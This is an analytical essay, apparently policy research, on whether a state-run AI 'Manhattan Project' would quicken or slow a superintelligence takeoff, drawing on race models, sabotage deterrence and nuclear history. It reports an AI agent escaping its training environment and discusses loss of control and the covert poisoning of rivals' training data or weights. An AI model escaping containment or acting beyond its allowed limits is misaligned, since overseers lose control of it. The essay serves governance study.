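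Katzke and Futerman think the argument for racing greatly overestimates the payoff for winning alone. It assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival, but this would give the rival a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Losing control of the system would also have terrible consequences for its owner. Control would be hardest if capability jumped quickly, which is also when a lead is most likely to be decisive. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few officials enormous power over their own country. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma.

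| Trust dilemma | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Here each country prefers to refrain if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, and neither side has to be certain that the other will refrain. With these numbers, if p is the probability that China refrains, the United States expects 10p from refraining and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so refraining is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because the payoffs differ so much, even imperfect checks on an agreement are useful.

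Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own table less drastically. They lower the payoff for winning alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these numbers, racing is as good as refraining if China refrains and better if China races, so a government with any doubt that China would refrain would still race. Their stronger argument, which the table leaves out, is that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

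The dispute therefore depends on whether winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, and governments will act on their own beliefs about this. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if they don't. If the officials consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build their own. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would change their decision, but officials who put the risk of losing control at 1% would need it cut to below 1%. A leader who believes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint and so faces a prisoner's dilemma.

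### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution competing teams give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

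Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to another team. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the lower safety costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

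More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Safety rises with μ, because when ability varies widely, a team gains little by taking risks.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows everything, the best team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. Both values of s are again capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

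| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger. It can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate.

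In the model, a merger could raise the risk of disaster if it makes the remaining teams more hostile to each other. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese competitor all know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 72%. If the American companies merge and the two remaining teams become complete enemies, with an enmity of 1, the chance falls only to 67%. If the original enmity was 0.25, the chance rises from 50% to 67%. These percentages illustrate the model and aren't forecasts.

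This comparison slightly understates the case for the merger, because the model draws both remaining teams' capabilities from the same range, while a merged American project would have far more chips. For a fully informed leader, safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin and e is enmity. If the merger doubles the American margin, it doubles safety, up to the maximum, but a doubling of enmity cancels the gain. The model does not include time, but a project that drops a three-month safety test from its takeoff finishes three months sooner, so a more hostile race would tend to produce a faster takeoff.

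### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would prevent a state project from finishing. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether that country keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. Because each country knows its rivals would do this, none dares to try building superintelligence.

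A rival would probably begin with espionage. Its agents or hackers could then secretly corrupt training data or model weights so that the finished model performed poorly. The developers might blame ordinary bugs. More open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, if at all, and a desperate government might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

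Hendrycks and colleagues use the Manhattan Project proposal as an example of what such deterrence would stop. They imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see and whose researchers include many Chinese citizens. Putting its data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. To prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, they want rivals to state in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services.

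The weakest part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is knowing when to attack. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear strike, an event nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a government has to attack a research project because of what it might produce. METR found that AI research at Anthropic had already sped up considerably, and no single event marked the start. A rival waiting for an obvious threshold could wait too long, while a nervous one might attack a project that was years from success.

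Rendall and colleagues also doubt that countries would carry out the threat. They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see that a takeoff was under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state project might use AI to find and fix its security flaws until cyberattacks no longer worked, leaving its rivals to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

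Rival states could credibly threaten secret sabotage because it is cheap and deniable. A threat of missile strikes is much less credible, but a project's leaders couldn't rule out such an attack.

### What sabotage would do to takeoff

A successful attack before takeoff would delay it but could also make it faster once it began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving, and that developers might eventually be able to advance without large data centres. They expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

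Like a pause, sabotage that stopped training runs but not chip factories would build up an overhang. After a two-year delay, a project that kept its share of the world's chips would have nine times as many as before. With λ at 0.5, its software would then improve three times as fast, shortening a one-year takeoff to four months.

An attack during takeoff would slow it down, but perhaps by less than the attackers hoped. With λ at 0.5, destroying half the project's chips would reduce its speed by only 29%, so six remaining months would become eight and a half. The attackers would have to destroy three-quarters of the chips to double the remaining time, and four-fifths to cancel the gain from merging five equal companies. The project would also keep its software as long as a copy of the weights survived. A blockade of Taiwan would hardly affect a three-month takeoff, which would run mostly on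 chips already installed, but it could slow one that lasted several years.

Attackers also need time to act. If a rival takes a month to notice a takeoff and two more to confirm it and agree on an attack, a three-month takeoff will be over before the attack begins. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that rivals could see a gradual approach to dominance coming and interfere. Sabotage is therefore most useful against slow takeoffs. Worse, a project that expects an attack has a reason to hide its progress and hurry through takeoff before anyone can respond.

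Deterrence would slow takeoff most reliably if it prevented the merger and the resulting jump in computing power.

### How the Soviet Union answered the bomb

The Soviet Union responded to the Allied atomic bomb effort with most of the measures a rival could use against an American AI project. In autumn 1941 its spies reported the findings of the British committee that thought a bomb was possible. Secrecy also helped reveal the effort, because in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

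The Soviet government restarted its own research that year but kept it small. In spring 1944 the main laboratory had fewer than a hundred people, while the American project employed more than a hundred thousand. The war left few resources to spare, and Soviet leaders did not fully trust their spies. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run his secret police, in charge, and told the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, not to look for cheaper methods.

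Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team, led by Igor Kurchatov, copied it and tested the copy on 29 August 1949. They had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they used the American one first because it was known to work, and didn't test theirs until 1951. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

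Even with a working design, the Soviet crash programme took four years, compared with two and a half for the Americans. The Soviet Union was short of uranium at first and had to build the mines, reactors and chemical plants needed to produce plutonium. A shortage of chips could limit a Chinese project in the same way. But stolen model weights are more useful than a stolen blueprint, because a thief with enough chips can run them at once, whereas the Soviets still had to build the bomb.

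The Soviet programme is also evidence against the harsher forms of deterrence. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not attack the Soviet programme, although even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive strike. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, American officials also seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They left it alone, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Poor intelligence may be one reason the United States did not act in the 1940s. In September 1949, CIA analysts did not yet know that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and they still thought the most likely date for its first was mid-1953.

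Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for years but ordered his crash programme only after it had succeeded. If China behaved in the same way, an American AI project would at first provoke spying and a modest programme, and the United States would face less competitive pressure during a takeoff than race models predict. But Stalin could wait for proof because the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1945 and still needed people to design better ones. A Chinese leader who expected a takeoff of a few months would have reason to respond while the American project was still a plan, because proof might come too late.

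## Whether one state would become dominant

A government that fears a rival's AI project mainly fears that the rival will dominate it. Researchers call the power to do this a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Nick Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A state can have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

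Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superiority that people often confuse. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue opponents, but everyone's nuclear deterrent still works. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has upset the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition.

The argument that a state project would produce one has four steps:

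1. One state gets ahead in AI.
2. Takeoff is fast enough to turn its lead into a large gap in capability.
3. The gap is large enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
4. The state uses its advantage before the rivals catch up.

All four steps have to hold, so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all four would be 24%. But a very fast takeoff would make the last three steps more likely to hold together, so the real chance could be a good deal higher than multiplying separate chances would give.

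### How six months can become five years

Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival. At today's pace, the rival's AI is only somewhat worse. Then the leader's AI takes over research and makes it ten times faster. The rival reaches the same point six months later, and by then the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The table shows progress in years at the old pace, starting from the moment the leader speeds up.

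| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 years |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 years |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 years |

The rival is six calendar months behind in every row. Once the rival's own research speeds up, the gap stops growing but does not close.

Many researchers take a tenfold speed-up seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts cover technology in general, which needs laboratories and factories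 as well as ideas. Five years of progress in AI software might therefore bring much less than five years of progress in weapons.

The main objection to the first step is that leads in AI are hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A rival can also learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees. If copying gave the rival a tenth of the leader's extra speed, the rival would reach its own takeoff after about three months, and the gap would peak at 2.6 years. If copying gave it half, the gap would peak at 11 months. Secrecy could therefore help a state project keep its lead, even if it slowed the project's research.

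If the rival stole the leader's model in the sixth month, it would close the software gap at once. But if the rival had one twenty-fifth as many chips and its research went a fifth as fast, as in the earlier example of a stolen model, the leader would be four years ahead again within another six months. One theft would not let the rival keep up unless it also got more chips.

The second step fails if takeoff is too slow. If AI only doubled the pace of research, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress. A gradual takeoff is harder to judge. If the pace rose steadily to ten times today's over five years, the same lead would be worth 1.2 years of progress after the first year and 4.8 years after the fifth. That is almost as much as in the sudden version, but the rival would have years to respond. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to interfere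 in that case, and they also think discoveries would spread across borders before a front-runner could pull away.

Nobody knows how large a lead in AI a state would need to become dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, reaching any particular level first, including AGI, would not by itself make a state dominant.

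### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear-armed state is safe from conquest as long as it can still destroy some of the attacker's cities after being attacked. To dominate it, a rival would need either a first strike that disarmed it completely or a nearly perfect defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make such a first strike possible. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) summarise his view that AI would use sensors to find the enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

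The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. If the target has 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025, and the attacker has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 45% chance that at least one survives. The attacker also couldn't know its chance was that high, because it would have no real attacks to learn from.

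A perfect missile defence would also not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Baikal, where enemy ships cannot hunt them.

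Economic superiority would not solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AI could make a state much better at conventional war without helping it much in a nuclear crisis.

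The best reason to doubt this reassuring view is that defences may change too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on defence planning, points out that governments usually need a very long time to change their strategic systems. A new class of missile submarine, for example, takes well over a decade to design and build. If AI greatly accelerated science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them.

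But a defender could quickly disperse its mobile launchers, keep bombers in the air and put out decoys. Goldstein and Salib add two measures that would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war: giving more people the authority to launch, and building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. The attacker would face delays, because it would have to manufacture those billions of drones after AI had designed them. For at least the first months after a takeoff, the defender could probably hide its old weapons faster than the attacker could build the new ones needed to find them.

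Another reply is that people can't predict what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that if we may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it and no government could be trusted to own it. He concedes that some capabilities, such as effective mind control, would defeat his argument. His argument is strong when applied to weapons that people can now describe, but weaker when applied to a project that has had several years of greatly accelerated science and automated factories, so the time available in the fourth step matters.

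Even if nuclear deterrence holds, winning would still bring large advantages. Goldstein and Salib expect the winner to do much better in proxy wars and other conflicts where its opponents would not risk nuclear war. If China won, the United States might be unable to stop its expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend American territory. Such subnuclear dominance could take away most of the losers' influence abroad while leaving them independent at home.

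### The case for racing undermines itself

The four steps depend on a sudden leap in capability, and Katzke and Futerman use this against the people who want to race. They call their argument an "internal critique" because it starts from the racers' own assumptions. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The case for racing therefore depends on an extremely fast leap. But such a leap would make losing control more likely, because developers would have very little time to find out whether methods that controlled one system still worked on a much more capable successor. It would also make losing control more damaging, because the system is assumed to be stronger than a superpower's armed forces.

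Katzke and Futerman find a similar problem in how rivals would react, and they consider three ways a project might avoid provoking an attack. First, rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Third, rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

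This makes it hard to defend the comfortable view that progress will be sudden enough to leave every rival helpless yet gradual enough for careful testing at each stage. It does not refute the view that the leap is coming no matter who builds the AI and that control will be fairly easy.

By the same reasoning, expecting a fast takeoff can help cause a state project. Officials would not worry much about a six-month lead if they expected takeoff to last for decades, but they might merge the country's AI companies at once if they expected it to last three months. Whether the merged project would then make takeoff faster is a separate question.

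Confusing correlation with causation would make projects look more powerful than they are. For example, takeoff might be fast in half of all possible futures, whatever governments do. If officials could partly tell which kind of future they were in, they might start a project in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones. Takeoff would then be fast in 80% of the futures with a project and 20% of those without one. Projects would seem to quadruple the chance of a fast takeoff even though they had no effect on it.

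Both claims could also be true. In the earlier example, merging five equal labs shortened takeoff from 12 months to about five because it pooled their chips. If officials ordered such a merger because they feared a fast takeoff, their fear would help cause one.

### Wonder weapon or electricity?

Some people reject the idea of a single decisive breakthrough. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry and most of its benefits coming after people reorganise their work around it. Electricity is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the productivity gains until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and machines.

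The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this history to military power in 2023. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Katzke and Futerman conclude from the same work that a state may not need to be at the frontier to remain competitive if the technology spreads gradually.

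Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this view into a proposal. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former American diplomat. They think it is "dangerous and misguided" to expect AGI to deliver a decisive advantage simply by existing. Following Ding, they argue that a country's power depends on how widely it can spread a technology through its economy. They take the Apollo program as their model because it was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses. The government would pay for AI education, shared data and offices that advise small businesses, like those that help American farmers adopt new methods. It would also fund approaches to AI that companies neglect, in case China succeeded with one of them.

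They also argue that a secret military project would damage public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with bombs and radiation dramatically slowed its adoption. They warn that China might win a contest of giant construction projects, because it planned to build 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. That warning looks weaker now that China is short of advanced chips rather than power.

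A programme for broad adoption would leave many chips serving businesses, schools and hospitals, while a Manhattan-style project would move as many as possible into AI research. Broad adoption should therefore produce a slower takeoff, unless the government or the companies switched the chips to research once AI became good enough to do the research.

The comparison with electricity has a serious gap because generators never designed better generators. If AI can improve itself within a few months, a laboratory could finish a takeoff before most businesses learned to use the model that started it. A country would gain little from excellent AI education in that time. The history of electricity is a better guide to what happens afterwards, when people have to turn a superintelligence's designs into factories, weapons and trained soldiers. Fearon expects this to require thousands of small decisions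 by people and organisations with different goals.

An AI could attack computer networks or plan a military campaign as soon as it had chips to run on, whereas drones and missile defences require mines, factories and training. A state that won a fast takeoff might gain an enormous advantage in cyberattacks within weeks but wait years for one in conventional weapons. The cyber advantage alone would probably not be decisive, because governments keep nuclear weapons largely disconnected from outside networks.

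### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

For four years, only the United States had atomic bombs, so no other country could retaliate in kind. If a technological lead easily turned into control of the world, it should have done so then.

At first the United States had very little to threaten anyone with. In September 1945 the air force asked General Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when he had material for one or two. The stockpile was nine bombs in mid-1946 and reached about 170 only in 1949. American bombers also needed bases in countries such as Britain to reach most Soviet targets.

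By 1949 the American war plan, called Trojan, listed 70 Soviet target areas for the air force to attack in about 30 days. *The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system* gives the number of bombs as 133. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of officers what the attack would achieve. In a top-secret report that May, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), the committee estimated that it could kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%.

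Even so, the Harmon committee did not expect the bombing by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. It thought the attack would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. It also thought the attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later. These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The committee still wanted as many bombs as possible, ready for early use, because nothing else could do such damage so quickly.

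The Soviet Union had a deterrent without a nuclear weapon. American planners believed it could send 120 divisions into Western Europe, and they considered the region practically indefensible. By mid-1947 the United States had one division there. It had cut its army from 8.3 million soldiers at the end of the war to under a million because the public wanted them home.

Some Americans did want to strike first. According to Gentile, who studied American plans for preventive war, the idea was widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning. But it conflicted with a strong American belief in never striking first, so leaders tended to be cryptic when they recommended it. In 1946 the government instead proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union refused.

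The monopoly was not much use for coercion either. In 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons. An airlift of food and coal sustained the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. James Franck and other physicists had warned in June 1945 that the United States could not keep its atomic discoveries secret indefinitely.

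This history is evidence against the third and fourth steps of the argument for dominance. The United States had the lead and the gap, but it had too few bombs and aircraft to win quickly, could not protect its allies in the meantime, and was unwilling to start a war. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, only slightly less than the gap of five years of progress in the earlier AI example.

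An AI monopoly could grow much faster than the American nuclear monopoly did, because copying an AI is much quicker than making another bomb. If AI sped up factories as much as it sped up research, a state might build in months an arsenal that took the United States most of the 1940s to build. The nuclear monopoly would be a much closer comparison if AI sped up only software.

The period fits the general-purpose view fairly well. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) describes the United States as the undisputed world power of those years, with Europe in ruins and Britain close to a financial crisis. The United States owed much of its influence to an economy that had come through the war almost undamaged. From 1948 it gave Western Europe about $13 billion in aid under the Marshall Plan, and in 1949 it formed a military alliance with many of the same countries. Those ties lasted long after the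 monopoly ended. Still, the bomb may have helped to persuade allies to join and to discourage a Soviet attack, and historians can't test what would have happened without it.

Officials in charge of an AI project might draw the more worrying lesson that the United States wasted its nuclear monopoly by waiting. If they expected their own monopoly to be short, they might use the AI before anyone had tested it properly.

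## Whether a single project could slow down

Pooling chips would let a state project go through takeoff faster than any company could. The project might still take longer, because it could pause. If one of five competing companies pauses, the other four carry on, and the one that paused loses customers and staff to them. A single project has no domestic competitors, and the government can forbid anyone else in the country to take its place.

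The main reason to think a state project would make a fast takeoff less likely is that a single project could stop. That would help only if someone used this power, and stopped for long enough to make up for the project's extra chips.

### How long the pause would have to be

In the earlier example, merging five equal labs shortened takeoff from 12 months to 5.4. The merged project would have to pause for 6.6 months partway through to take as long as one lab would have taken alone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it pauses for two years and a 70% chance that it doesn't pause at all. The merger would then lengthen the average takeoff slightly, from 12 months to 12.6, but it would also make a very fast takeoff more likely, because there would be a 70% chance of takeoff lasting only 5.4 months.

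Competing companies can sometimes pause too. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Competition seems to make pausing difficult but not impossible, although a company that can manage a short pause might not be able to stop for two years.

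A government can also halt laboratories without owning them. Congress, for example, could order five companies to stop training larger models. Merging the companies into one project would only reduce the number of people who have to agree and let officials inside the project see what its AI does without relying on companies' reports. These changes could matter a lot in a takeoff of a few months, which might be over before Congress passed a law.

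### A national project that turns into a halt

Some opponents of a state project also see this advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), compares a US national project with lightly regulated companies, mutual threats of sabotage, and a worldwide halt, which it favours. It rates the risk of losing control as high for both the national project and the companies. Compared with the companies, it gives the project a lower risk of misuse by terrorists, because fewer people would have access to its models, but a higher risk of war and lasting dictatorship.

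The national project that Barnett and Scher describe would be designed to move fast, using AI systems as automated researchers to reach superintelligence before other countries. But they think it could make a later slowdown simpler, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. If its leaders decided that the race was too dangerous, they could redirect the project to build the technology needed to enforce a halt. Much of its earlier work would still be useful, including export controls, guarded model weights and intelligence on other countries' AI. The project would also need what they call a "verification megaproject" to check that everyone complied.

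It is less clear why the leaders would choose to slow down. Barnett and Scher point out that the people in power might have to give it up. They ask what warning signs should trigger the decision, but leave that to further research. Their main worry is that a developer has to move slowly both to notice problems and to solve them, so "racing sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". A project in a hurry could therefore miss the evidence that it should stop.

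They also suggest that the project could pursue one strategic capability instead of superintelligence. This would let it keep its AI weaker and might avoid most of the takeoff. Its leaders would then have to resist using the chips and researchers they already had to go further.

The option to halt may not last, either. As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips to build a dangerous system, so inspectors have to watch more hardware. *The Closing Window*, a paper MIRI published in June 2026, describes how governments could lose the ability to slow or stop advanced AI. A project that raced until it saw clear danger might try to enforce a halt too late.

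### Brakes inside the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a project that can stop. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. Her two priorities concerning pace are that the project should keep assessing how hard it is to make AI behave as intended, and that it should remain willing to give up rapid AGI development if it can't do it safely.

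Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. They would send the request to one senior person on duty. That person would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of it. The employee might have to justify the halt to two internal teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally from a board.

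The board would also control four checkpoints for each model: before its initial training, after that training, before anyone uses it inside the project, and before it gets access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the project would wait if the evidence were unclear or the board were divided.

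Even routine checks could take a lot of time. If each checkpoint took two weeks, the checks would add eight weeks per model. A takeoff that needed three successive models would then last about five and a half months longer, which is most of the time the merger saved.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research. She argues that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Such a limit would also directly restrict how fast takeoff could be. If superintelligence were ten years of research away at the old pace, a limit of 30 times would allow a takeoff of four months, while a limit of five times would make it last at least two years. But the board would need a reliable measure of the speed-up. Estimates from METR's data on Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, so the project's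 staff could argue for a long time about whether they had reached a limit of two.

A single project could at least apply one set of thresholds. Anthropic's policy in 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. But a government could also allow itself to lower safeguards if China was overtaking it.

Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI. Her design would therefore produce a slow takeoff if leaders followed those rules under pressure.

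### The bomb project after Germany's defeat

There are good political reasons to expect that the project's leaders wouldn't slow down. Congress would have funded the project to beat a rival, and the president would have chosen managers who could build quickly. Anyone who proposed a pause would have to explain why the country should now let the rival catch up. *AI 2040* does not expect whoever wins the present race to slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk of extinction. A government that had publicly joined the race could find slowing down even harder.

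The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose, beating Germany to the bomb, before it finished. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The work sped up anyway. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. The first test came ten weeks after the surrender.

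Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat later recalled that people most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work.

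Other scientists objected from inside the project. In June 1945 James Franck's committee in Chicago argued against a surprise attack on Japan. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused public terms of surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Groves held on to it and President Truman never saw it. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes, four physicists did advise the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

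### How much can one case prove?

The petition is limited evidence about whether a project could slow down, because Szilard and Franck objected to how the government might use the bomb and did not ask the laboratory to stop building it. Their failure shows that the leaders could ignore dissent, but not how they would have answered a request for a pause.

Circumstances also favoured continuing the project. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders hoped the bomb would end the fighting. They had already spent most of the money, and the factories had begun to deliver bomb material. There was also no risk that the bomb would act against its builders. The closest equivalent was the fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it would not, so nobody had to decide whether to delay the project to avoid a serious risk of killing everyone. The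 leaders of an AI project might face that decision, and fear for their own lives would be a much stronger reason to stop than Rotblat had.

State weapons programmes sometimes end. The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because it feared German and Japanese ones. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His decision was enough to end the programme because no private company could carry on the work.

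This is a good example of the power a state project would have, but it is an easier case than AI. Biological weapons added little to the strength of a country with thousands of nuclear bombs, whereas a government that had founded a project to reach superintelligence would presumably think superintelligence decisive. Opponents of an AI pause could also point out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

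The Manhattan Project shows how easily a new purpose can replace a project's original one, especially when the work is nearly finished. If the leaders of an AI project discovered that China was far behind, they could likewise find other reasons to continue, such as curing diseases or strengthening their lead. However, one case can't establish that projects founded to win a race never stop.

### Slowing the companies where they are

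In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They could do this in public, but when Szilard tried to publish his petition after Hiroshima, the army refused to allow it. A secret state project could similarly prevent the people best placed to warn about it from speaking out.

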